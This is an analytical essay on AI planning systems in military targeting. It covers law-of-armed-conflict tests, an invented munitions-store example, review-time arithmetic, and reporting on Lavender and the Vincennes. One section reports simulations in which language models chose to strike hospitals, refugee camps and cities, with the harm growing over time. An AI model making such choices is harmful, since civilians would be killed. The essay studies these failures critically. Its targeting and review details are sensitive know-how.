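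Suppose a designer replaces the judgment of whether an approaching car is hostile with a hostility score and sets the threshold at 0.80. A car scoring 0.81 is then fired on while one scoring 0.79 passes, though the evidence about them is nearly the same. A driver whose brakes have failed may also score higher than a bomber who approaches slowly, and bombers will learn to do this.

Setting the threshold is also a command decision, even if it doesn't look like one. Suppose 10,000 cars pass, five of them carrying attackers. At 0.80 the system flags four attackers and 100 innocent drivers, and at 0.95 it flags two attackers and ten innocent drivers. A commander should decide whether to endanger 90 more innocent drivers to stop two more attackers. If an engineer picked 0.80 because it gave the best accuracy in testing, no commander has made that decision.

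A language model could account for more of the context than a fixed number does. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested several on 136 military scenarios for compliance with the law of armed conflict. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had a compliance score of 92 percent, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on equipment in the field, scored 31 percent. Most violations occurred because a model missed a constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer more often than Claude but complied less when it did answer, so refusing was not a sign of good judgment. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on US rules of engagement as well as the law of war and military ethics regulations, and also found critical gaps. Later models may well do better, but for now these results support using a language model to point out constraints that a reviewer may have missed, not to certify that the reviewer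 missed none.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes much further and proposes turning the rules of engagement, the targeting directives and even the commander's intent into executable clauses, which a "legal interlock" would apply before the system acts. A legal officer would review the clauses, and a registry would record who approved each mission plan. On this view, the interlock applies the commander's judgment to every engagement at machine speed. The proposal has some merit. A commander may think more clearly when writing rules in calm conditions than when approving strikes in the middle of the night, and the record would show who set the limits.

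But a clause contains only the judgment its author made when writing it. The US standing rules are meant to give commanders enough of the reasoning behind a policy to handle situations nobody foresaw, and they state that rules "can never substitute for their sound judgment". If a ceasefire begins at noon, an officer can see that a lawful strike at 14:00 no longer serves anyone's intent, but the interlock will block the strike only if someone wrote a clause about ceasefires or remembered to update the plan.

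### The munitions store fails on age

The invented operation has two special rules. At least two independent sources, none older than seven days, must support the identification of a target. If the staff expect a strike to kill any civilians, a higher commander must approve it. The reviewer belongs to a brigade, so the higher commander here is the division commander.

The proposal plausibly serves the mission but is incomplete. Destroying shells fits the commander's intent, provided the store still holds any and the guns depend on it. The timing is harder to justify, because the only reason in the packet for striking at 14:00 is that the first aircraft is free then. Waiting until 03:00 would let another night's shells through if trucks leave the store at dusk, but would achieve the same effect with less expected harm if they leave at dawn.

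The store meets the rules of engagement on status, area and both lists, but fails because the latest image is 40 days old, 33 days past the limit. The database entry has no date, and an analyst may have written it from that same image, in which case the packet has one source instead of two. A brigade also can't approve the strike at 14:00, because the estimate is two deaths. For 03:00 the estimate is 0 to 1, and it is arguable whether that counts as "expecting" a death. The reviewer shouldn't pick the reading that keeps the decision at brigade. Cole and colleagues tell commanders to seek clarification when a rule is unclear.

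The reviewer writes:

> We are returning this plan for new evidence. The rules require two independent sources no older than seven days, but the identification rests on imagery 40 days old and an undated database entry that may derive from it. We need new imagery of the building and its neighbours, and a recent report of a different kind that does not repeat the database. Both must still be no older than seven days at the time of the strike. We also need to know when trucks leave the store and how many days of shells the guns already hold, and we need a new harm estimate for both times. The 14:00 option requires division approval. We should also ask division whether a range of 0 to 1 requires it.

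A drone flight that afternoon and a newly intercepted message about shell deliveries could fix the problem. Running the classifier again on the old image wouldn't help, because the software has to count the seven days from when the camera took the picture, not from the date of the new result. The division commander's signature wouldn't help either, because approving the expected deaths and having current evidence are separate requirements. If the staff think seven days is too strict, they can ask whoever issued the rule to change it.

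If the 10 percent chance of a change in 40 days reflects a steady risk, the seven-day limit reduces that chance to a little under 2 percent. The same limit would be far too long for a missile launcher that moves every night and needlessly short for a bridge. The new flight may also show an empty yard with the doors open, in which case the proposal fails the mission check and there is no need to consult division.

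## Checking a plan against the law of armed conflict

In the invented operation, a drone photographs the munitions store that afternoon and again at 03:00. The images show crates of shells in the yard and two army trucks beside them. In a message intercepted the same night, the enemy's gunners ask the store for a delivery. Two independent sources less than seven days old now support the identification, as the rules of engagement require, so the legal adviser can turn to the law of armed conflict.

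The adviser applies three tests to the plan. The first is distinction, which determines whether the force may attack the target at all. The second is proportionality, which determines whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The third is precautions, which requires the force to do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians. A plan must pass all three. The commander considers the adviser's advice, makes the decision and is accountable for it.

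The tests come mainly from Articles 51, 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but customary law still applies to them. Its rules bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as binding. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the rules on the conduct of hostilities appear in both the Protocol and customary law, which covers civil wars as well as wars between states.

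### Distinction

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective, and so a lawful target, if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Its destruction, capture or neutralization must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The store meets both, because the guns fire its shells and would run short without them. If the enemy had returned the building to a furniture dealer three weeks ago, it would be a civilian object again, even if the database still listed it as a munitions store.

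"Purpose" means intended future use, so an empty store can still qualify if there is good evidence that the enemy plans to refill it. Software can't identify such a plan just by counting the trucks in the yard. The law has no separate category for "dual-use" objects such as power stations and railway bridges. A bridge that carries both tanks and commuters is a military objective if it meets the two conditions; otherwise it is a civilian object. If it is a military objective, the harm to the commuters counts under the other two tests.

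When there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a house, a school or a place of worship for military action, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it isn't. This presumption bears on the strike on the school in Minab, which killed at least 157 people according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026). In 2023, the Pentagon added to its law of war manual a broader presumption that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

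Those who plan or decide on an attack must also "do everything feasible to verify" the target. The Protocol lists this duty among the precautions, but an adviser has to deal with it here, because the answer on distinction is only as good as the checking behind it. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty covers every stage at which a civilian could end up on the target list. For the store, the stages would be:

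1. **Legal qualification.** Someone decides that the enemy's munitions stores, as a class, are military objectives.
2. **Method.** Someone chooses how to find them, for instance with analysts alone or with a classifier whose results analysts check.
3. **Features.** Someone chooses the signs that mark a store, such as crates, guards and army trucks.
4. **Classification.** The software labels this building a store, and an analyst agrees or disagrees.
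5. **Identification and location.** The crew confirm that the building below them is the one that the analysts examined.

A mistake at any stage can kill civilians. If the only features the software looks for are crates and trucks, it will also flag a food warehouse, even when it works as designed. The last stage failed during the Kosovo war, when NATO aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building. Wolf therefore rejects the idea that the human operator at the end can fulfill the whole duty. Whoever chose the method and the features could also have prevented the mistake.

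During a review, the reviewer usually can't change the features the classifier uses, but can find out what they are. If the reviewer knows that the classifier relies on crates and trucks, a guard post or blast wall in the image is more useful evidence than a third photograph of crates.

### Proportionality

Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected deaths, injuries and damage among civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The adviser needs forecasts of both the harm and the military gain, which have no common unit. Two expected civilian deaths would be hard to justify to destroy one parked truck, but much easier to justify if the target were a rocket launcher about to fire on a town.

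Software is most useful for estimating collateral damage. The estimate combines how far the weapon's blast and fragments reach, how strong the nearby buildings are and how many people are likely to be in them at that hour. Language models can add evidence from reports that staff have no time to read. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Target Workbench, a Palantir application used by the US Air Force, whose optional AI tools scan written reports and other unstructured data for signs that civilians may be at risk. For example, a patrol report might mention that a clinic has moved in next to the target, which could change the estimate.

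The estimate doesn't settle the legal question, because it leaves out the military gain. It may also leave out much of the harm. An estimate for the bomb alone omits the shells inside the store, which may explode too. It also omits the illness that dirty water may cause a week later if the blast disables a pumping station. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the organisation's law blog, treats such indirect, cumulative and systemic effects on civilian infrastructure as part of both proportionality and precautions. A staff that strikes one electrical substation a night therefore has to consider how losing the fifth will affect a hospital that coped with the loss of the first four.

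A military may also set a cut-off for expected civilian deaths, above which a senior official has to approve the strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites reported American cut-offs of 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. These cut-offs are policy and determine who must approve a strike, not whether it is lawful. In Iraq, a strike expected to kill 29 civilians for a trivial military gain would still have been unlawful, while one expected to kill 31 could have been lawful if the gain were great enough. The cut-offs are easy to misuse, because an officer who sees an estimate of 29 under a limit of 30 may feel that the strike has already been judged lawful.

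Lawyers judge the commander's answer by the standard of the "reasonable commander". A UN war crimes tribunal gave the best-known version in 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. The test is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Hindsight doesn't count, so if a bus that nobody could have foreseen turns into the street as the bomb falls, the deaths don't make the decision unlawful. Two reasonable commanders may disagree about a close case without either breaking the law.

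The standard is stricter about what a commander should have known. Wolf quotes lawyers from the same tribunal, who wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. A planning system's on-screen warning that the imagery is old therefore counts as available information, even if the commander clicked past it. A commander who keeps a good tool switched off when it would have shown children in the yard may also have failed to make reasonable use of what was available.

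Subordinates who carry out an attack also have to judge whether it is proportionate. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's 2016 revision of its Law of War Manual discusses at length how they share this assessment with the commander who orders the attack. A pilot may see people entering the target area whom the commander can't see, but can't know the target's value to the whole campaign.

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI is already making the way militaries apply the law's relatively indeterminate terms more mechanical and more objective. Some consistency would be welcome, since two headquarters can reach opposite answers on the same facts. However, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that over-reliance on computed models can displace the contextual judgment that proportionality requires, and may normalize civilian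 harm. This warning seems stronger against letting software judge whether harm is "excessive" than against letting it estimate deaths. Developers can test a model's estimate of deaths against what happened, but no later event will show whether the military gain was worth the lives lost.

### Precautions

A proportionate attack can still be unlawful, because Article 57 also requires "all feasible precautions" in the choice of weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm. The attacker might use a smaller bomb or a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, or attack from a different direction or at a different hour. The attacker must also give an effective warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

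Which precautions the law requires depends largely on the word "feasible", usually defined as practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this to mean that a precaution is feasible if the harm it would prevent outweighs the military disadvantage it would cause, such as a delay, extra risk to the crew or a greater chance of missing the target. This differs from the proportionality test, which weighs the harm of an attack against its advantage, because it considers only the effects of one change to the plan.

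Software could do much of the comparison between options. A planner working by hand may compare two times of day, while software can compare every half-hour with several munitions and directions of attack. But ranking the options by speed can put safer ones far down the list, so the adviser should ask for the option with the lowest expected harm that still achieves the effect, and for an explanation of its drawbacks.

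Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force which deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets and assessing harm can't use lack of time as an excuse. This seems right when the deadline exists because the force wants to carry out more strikes a day, but less so when an enemy launcher will disappear in four minutes.

The duty to take precautions continues after a commander approves the plan. In a talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), the speaker describes it as a continuous obligation that usually applies up to the execution of an attack and sometimes during it. It falls on whoever has both the authority and the practical ability to act. Some states hold that certain precautions concern only commanders above a particular level, but the speaker sees no basis for that in the Protocol.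 Under Article 57, an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. For example, a crew that sees a wedding party at the target must hold fire even if a commander has approved the attack.

### The munitions store at 14:00 and 03:00

The staff also answer the reviewer's other questions. The date is the 14th, and the guns have enough shells for two days. Trucks leave the store at about 05:00 each day, so a strike at 14:00 today and one at 03:00 tomorrow would destroy much the same stock. The store is between a joinery and a tyre repair shop, which both close at 17:00, though a watchman sometimes sleeps in the joinery. The nearest homes are far enough away to be safe even if the shells explode. The division commander wants to approve any plan whose casualty estimate includes a possible death, so a strike at either time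 needs the commander's approval.

The adviser notices that the packet compares only two times and asks for a third, half an hour after the shops close.

| Time of strike | Expected civilian deaths | Range | Stock destroyed if trucks leave at 05:00 | Stock destroyed if trucks leave at 19:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 2 | 0 to 9 | All | All |
| 17:30 | 0.5 | 0 to 2 | All | All |
| 03:00 | 0.3 | 0 to 1 | All | Only what the trucks left behind |

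Attacking the store would pass the test of distinction at any of these times, and probably the test of proportionality too. Without the store, the guns would run short on the 16th, four days before the date in the commander's intent. A reasonable commander could accept two expected deaths to achieve that, though some might hesitate at the possibility of nine.

Proportionality alone would allow a strike at 14:00, but waiting until 03:00 would prevent 1.7 expected deaths. Suppose waiting adds a 5 percent chance that the trucks leave early, and another aircraft is available at 03:00. Waiting is then almost certainly a feasible precaution, and a strike at 14:00 would break the law even though the expected harm wasn't excessive. The original packet's reason for 14:00, that the first aircraft is free then, would matter only if no later aircraft could do the job.

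Suppose a second message shows that tonight's trucks will leave at 19:00 with most of the shells. Waiting until 03:00 would then give up most of the advantage, so it would no longer be feasible. Attacking at 14:00 would still be unlawful, because at 17:30 the shells will still be there and the joiners will have gone home. A reviewer who had only the two original times, 14:00 and 03:00, might have approved 14:00 in good faith.

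These estimates are also less exact than they look, so nobody should choose between 0.5 and 0.3 based on that difference. If the trucks leave at 05:00, a commander could reasonably prefer 17:30 because the crew can see in daylight whether anyone is still in the yard.

### How often language models chose civilian targets

Drinkall's benchmark measured how often language models choose targets that would fail the first test. It consisted of 90 simulations of an air war. In each, one language model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions, ranging from messages and peace offers to air strikes. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, including five on military targets, such as an airbase, and five on dual-use targets, such as a railway station. The other five were on targets that Drinkall classed as purely civilian: a commercial airport,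 a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played ten simulations set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
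| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A simulation contained 252 actions if every country used all of its actions, and LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes made up about 1.4 percent of that total. A reviewer who sampled a few dozen actions could easily have seen none of these strikes, even though two simulations in three included at least one. The number of civilian strikes varied little by region, and only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant.

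The choices also grew more harmful as the war went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a simulated death toll based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A planning system that behaved well in a short test might therefore behave worse in the second week of an operation, when its reviewers have got used to agreeing with it.

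The setup probably made the models look more aggressive than they would be on a military staff. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall says may have encouraged the models to strike. The models played governments in a crisis instead of drafting targets under a commander's orders, and the study had no human players for comparison. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 date from 2024 and Gemini-2.5 from 2025, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The WARBENCH results are a more recent guide.

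The differences between models may stay relevant longer than the rates. Drinkall concludes that a military that chooses a model also chooses a legal and moral risk. Who sets the limit on that risk is disputed. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, see the question of who determines the legal, ethical and safety limits as central to the conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The answer doesn't change who is legally responsible, because a language model can't break the law of armed conflict, which binds people, including the person who approves the model's proposal.

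### Legal decisions before the legal review

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, conclude that AI planning systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. These steps have legal consequences, and the software can reduce or even exclude human involvement in them. Dorsey and Bo therefore dispute the claim, often made by militaries, that such systems are harmless because a human still decides. They examine how the targeting cycle puts the duty to take precautions into practice, and how the Israel Defense Forces have reportedly used AI since October 2023. Speed, system errors and human biases each weaken the review, and Dorsey and Bo are most concerned about their combined effect. They want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

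The best-known example is Lavender. As Wolf recounts, *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that this system rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 as possible members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a proposed target, and the operator reportedly checked only that the person was male, a check that about half of all civilians would pass. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted operators when the target reached home, so the attack would happen where relatives might be present.

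The facts are in dispute. Israel has answered that critics should look at the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets as they would without AI. If so, Dorsey and Bo's conclusion has less support in Israel's case, though their point about the cycle would still hold. A legal adviser who receives a name and an address at step three can test proportionality and timing, but can't properly test distinction without knowing what put the name on the list, including the threshold.

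### When every strike is lawful

Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa raise a problem that would remain even if all these checks worked. The law of armed conflict consists of prohibitions and permissions, with no general duty to attack. Their paper, *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, calls the most harm the law allows a "ceiling" and the harm forces actually do a "floor". Armies have usually stayed well below the ceiling, whether because a soldier took pity on an enemy, a government wanted an easier peace, or the staff couldn't find more targets.

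They first made this argument, at greater length, about autonomous weapons in *Programmed to Obey* (2025). A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target it finds would turn the law's permission to attack into an order. They don't think this objection generally extends to planning systems, because the human can still decline to strike, even when their choice is constrained.

Planning systems can remove the practical limit on how many targets a force has. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day, or 18,250 a year. If each strike killed one civilian, striking every target would raise the yearly toll from 100 to 18,250. The proportionality test wouldn't prevent this, because it applies to one attack at a time and each strike could pass. *Modern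 Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that one European general hopes to identify 3,000 targets a day.

Shereshevsky describes two ways to tighten the proportionality rule for strikes that a planning system has helped to prepare. The first is to presume a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold were one expected death, the strike on the store at 14:00 would be presumed unlawful, but those at 17:30 and 03:00 would not. The second is to allow strikes prepared with such a system only against high-value targets.

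Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" is hard to define, and that the enemy might respond by placing more of its troops and weapons among civilians. Another difficulty is that a rule that applied only to AI-assisted strikes would give a force a reason to hide its use of AI, or to go back to a slower method that makes more mistakes. Forces could also come to treat a fixed threshold as an allowance, as they could with the Iraq cut-off.

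It is also uncertain how much restraint ever depended on a shortage of targets. Shereshevsky calls the argument theoretical and leaves open whether armies fighting a bitterly hated enemy in a city would destroy much less without these systems. The bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War needed no software. Aircraft and munitions set limits as well, and a brigade with twelve attacks a night can't use 3,000 targets. (Shereshevsky has separately tested whether people defer to a system's targeting advice, and found no sign that they do.)

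A longer list of targets could even protect civilians. When several similar targets are available, a military staff must choose the one least dangerous to civilians, but this duty has little effect if the staff has found only one munitions store. With fifty to choose from, it can avoid those beside workshops and homes, provided the commander wants only five good targets.

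## Reviewing when time is short

A longer target list helps civilians only if someone has time to compare the targets on it. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the software.

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each target, a thousand targets take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 21 people. At 20 seconds each, they take one person less than six hours. These figures only illustrate how review time affects staffing. They don't estimate how long the real reviews took, because staff had prepared many of these targets before the war.

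The first day was also unusual. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. The table compares how many reviewers each rate would require if each person worked eight hours, rounded up to whole people.

| Review time per target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers for 1,000 targets a day | Reviewers for 342 targets a day |
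|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 125 | 43 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 625 | 214 |

A staff of eight could have given every target ten minutes on an average day, but less than four minutes on the first day. The table also covers only one reviewer per target. If an analyst, a targeting officer and a legal adviser each need ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets a day takes 63 people.

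The software will probably get faster. CSIS cites an anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Lawyers' reading speed has not increased to match this combined fiftyfold gain.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Having enough reviewers for the average load isn't enough, because proposals don't arrive evenly. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for one reviewer who takes packets in order:

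W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ is the average number of packets arriving per hour, μ is the average number the reviewer can finish per hour, and W is the average time in hours from a packet's arrival to the decision. The formula assumes that packets arrive at random and that most reviews are short while a few are long.

A reviewer who averages ten minutes per packet can finish six an hour. If five arrive each hour, W, the average time from a packet's arrival to the end of its review, is 1/(6 − 5), or one hour, of which fifty minutes is waiting. If 5.7 arrive, W is 1/0.3, or 3.3 hours. A 14 percent increase in workload more than triples the delay, even though the reviewer can still keep up on average, because idle minutes in a quiet spell can't be used to review packets that arrive in the next rush. At six arrivals an hour or more, the queue keeps growing.

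The same formula explains why reviewers start to hurry. If the reviewer with 5.7 arrivals an hour spends eight minutes on each packet instead of ten, W falls from 3.3 hours to 33 minutes. People waiting will notice the improvement at once, but it may take weeks to discover what the reviewer missed by spending two minutes less on each packet.

Evidence also ages while a packet waits for review. In the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) reported that Israel was carrying out so many attacks in Gaza that hours often passed between assessing the risk to civilians and striking. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two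 women. Checking again just before a strike would catch such changes, but it would also take up reviewers' time.

### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that scored residents of Gaza as possible militants. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*. One of them, a senior officer called B., said he spent 20 seconds on each suggested target, checking only that the person was a man, and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

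The 20 seconds were one officer's estimate of how long he took to confirm a suspected junior militant, before a separate check of the expected harm to civilians. According to Abraham's sources, the army allowed this shortcut about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's suggestions by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. If the same accuracy held, it marked 3,700 of them wrongly, and checking that the target was male would have caught few of those errors. B. said a common mistake was to identify a man who had been given a militant's phone, such as the militant's son or older brother.

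Israel's military, the IDF, rejects this account. In a reply to The Guardian, it described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition.

Later reporting by Dwoskin (2024), in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, complicates both accounts. Dwoskin found that vetting a suggestion from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system, took between three minutes and five hours. About 300 soldiers staffed the operation around the clock. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite this investigation when they call the early reports of seconds-long decisions probably incorrect.

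But the same investigation supports much of what Abraham's sources said. Two people told The Washington Post that at the start of the war the military reduced the human intelligence it required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Another said that at certain times staff only had to confirm that the target was male. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction.

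Kingsley's reporting suggests why the accounts differ. At least eight officers said verification varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units his name in Lavender was enough. The Israeli military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Both accounts could be true, since some officers may not have followed the policy.

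Most likely, some units did 20-second checks early in the war and nobody outside the military knows how common they were. Most of the sources are anonymous, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

The Conversation relays a report in which an Israeli intelligence source called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". If 300 soldiers did nothing but vet names for eight hours a day, they could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in under three days. At five hours a name, they would need eleven weeks. These are minimum times, because the real staff had other work, including targets from the Gospel. Still, a short check of every name seems to have been feasible, though a thorough one wasn't at the pace the commanders wanted.

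The military partly chose that pace. Officers told Kingsley that the air force used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days, and five said the military encouraged many officers to propose a certain number of new targets each day. B. told Abraham that on days when targets ran out, the army attacked people with lower scores. This made review harder, because lower scores presumably meant weaker evidence.

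### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Hurried reviewers can also reject a system's correct information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, can guide interceptors to them, and let the crew choose how much to automate.

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack. They were already fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. The Navy also trained its crews to put their own judgment ahead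 of the system's.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three people. The system was wrong and the crews trusted it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the battery was in a semi-automatic mode, and a human confirmed the attack on a target the system had misidentified. Army guidance was to use the automatic mode by default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. Critics said the training drilled crews in routines instead of exercising their judgment. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and technical failures, including unsuitable displays and software.

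Teaching crews to trust their equipment more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot errors more likely. In both cases the crews seem to have filled gaps in their knowledge with what they expected to see. A more useful precaution is to decide beforehand which fact could show that the expectation is wrong, and have someone check it. On the Vincennes, a second sailor could have read out the altitude twice, a few seconds apart. This would have taken little time, although a frightened crew might still have misread the numbers.

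### Gaining time, and what it costs

More reviewers would help most with a steady overload. The 21 people who could give 1,000 targets ten minutes each would form three shifts of seven, with everyone busy 99 percent of the time. Under the assumptions of the queueing formula, packets would eventually wait nearly three hours on average before anyone opened them. With an eighth reviewer on each shift, or 24 people in all, the average wait would be about six minutes. Three more people seems a small addition compared with the staff that software saves, since the Army cell that used Maven in exercises matched the work of more than 2,000 people with about 20. But experienced analysts and lawyers are scarce, and untrained reviewers may do little more than click to approve. Even a well-staffed process can fail, as it has on Aegis ships, where several qualified sailors normally take part in identifying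 an aircraft.

A minimum review time, set by a commander or by law, would prevent three-second approvals, but it would also limit how many actions a force can approve. If the minimum is ten minutes and seven packets arrive each hour, a lone reviewer falls behind by at least one packet an hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, a new packet waits at least 80 minutes. A minimum also can't ensure a careful review, because an officer can open the packet and look at something else, or treat ten minutes as enough for a case that needs thirty.

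Sorting proposals by risk lets a staff spend more time where mistakes would do the most harm. With the same 167 hours, they could spend 3 minutes on each of 800 low-risk proposals and 38 minutes on each of the other 200. But if 20 dangerous proposals are mistakenly sorted into the 800, each gets 3 minutes instead of the 10 it would have had without sorting. The staff should fully review a random sample of the proposals rated low-risk, although this uses up part of the time they saved.

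When reviewers can't check every target thoroughly, expected harm and doubt about the identification would be better criteria than military importance for deciding which to check. One of Abraham's sources defended saving the verification effort for senior commanders, because a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time. But a strike can kill a family whether the man the software picked is supposedly senior or junior, and the evidence about junior members was often thinner.

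Sorting cases by expected harm depends on how accurately that harm is estimated. A soldier told The Washington Post about a program that gave a building a green light if no more than 25 percent of its residents were thought to remain. A building with 40 residents could get a green light with ten people still inside. The program estimated the percentage from mobile phones in the whole district, so it missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. A green light meant that the case could go to a commander for a decision, but a commander in a hurry might easily think it meant the building was empty.

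### Approving in advance or supervising

Militaries can also gain time by doing the careful work before the fighting starts, as Israel did with its pre-war target bank. Analysts needed at least two independent sources for each target and had to keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer validated each target before it entered the bank. This takes a lot of labour, and a bank can run out of targets. A former Israeli chief of staff said that analysts produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year without the Gospel software, which produced 100 a day.

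A commander can also approve a kind of action in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes this for autonomous weapons that act too fast, too slowly or in too great numbers for a person to follow. It bases the idea on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", commanders would set out what a system may do in future situations. They would first work with the system in trials, exercises and simulations, slowing down its fastest actions so that they could examine each decision.

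A directive for a planning system might approve strikes on missile launchers for the next two days along one stretch of road with no houses within 500 metres. When the system proposed a strike, the reviewer would need to check only that the target was a launcher, that it was on that stretch of road and that nobody was near it. The reviewer might be able to make these three checks in four minutes, which would be too little time for a full review.

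Preparing a directive takes many hours, and the approval covers only the situations the commander imagined. If refugees start to camp along the road, the absence of houses no longer means that civilians are absent. Devitt leaves the hardest parts, setting the specific limits and assessing the risks, to whoever writes each directive. The medical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while the people beside the road haven't agreed to any risk.

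A force could also move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop", so that the system acts unless a supervisor stops it. Aegis and Patriot can operate this way. This saves time because the system doesn't wait for approval. But at one strike every 86 seconds, a lone supervisor who needed ten minutes to examine each strike could examine only about one in seven, and the rest would go ahead unexamined.

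Letting software act unless somebody objects may be acceptable when a ship faces a salvo of missiles and hesitation could sink it. It is much harder to justify for a list of buildings. Software that carried out its own strike proposals this way would probably also count as an autonomous weapon and would need the Pentagon's two senior reviews.

### When the time runs out

If nobody has reached a decision by the deadline, the default determines what happens. In 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the US Navy published a training manual that covers what to do when an aircraft doesn't answer a radio query meant to identify it as friendly. If time is short, crews "must assume that the contact is an enemy". This default protects the ship but endangers any friendly or civilian aircraft whose equipment is broken.

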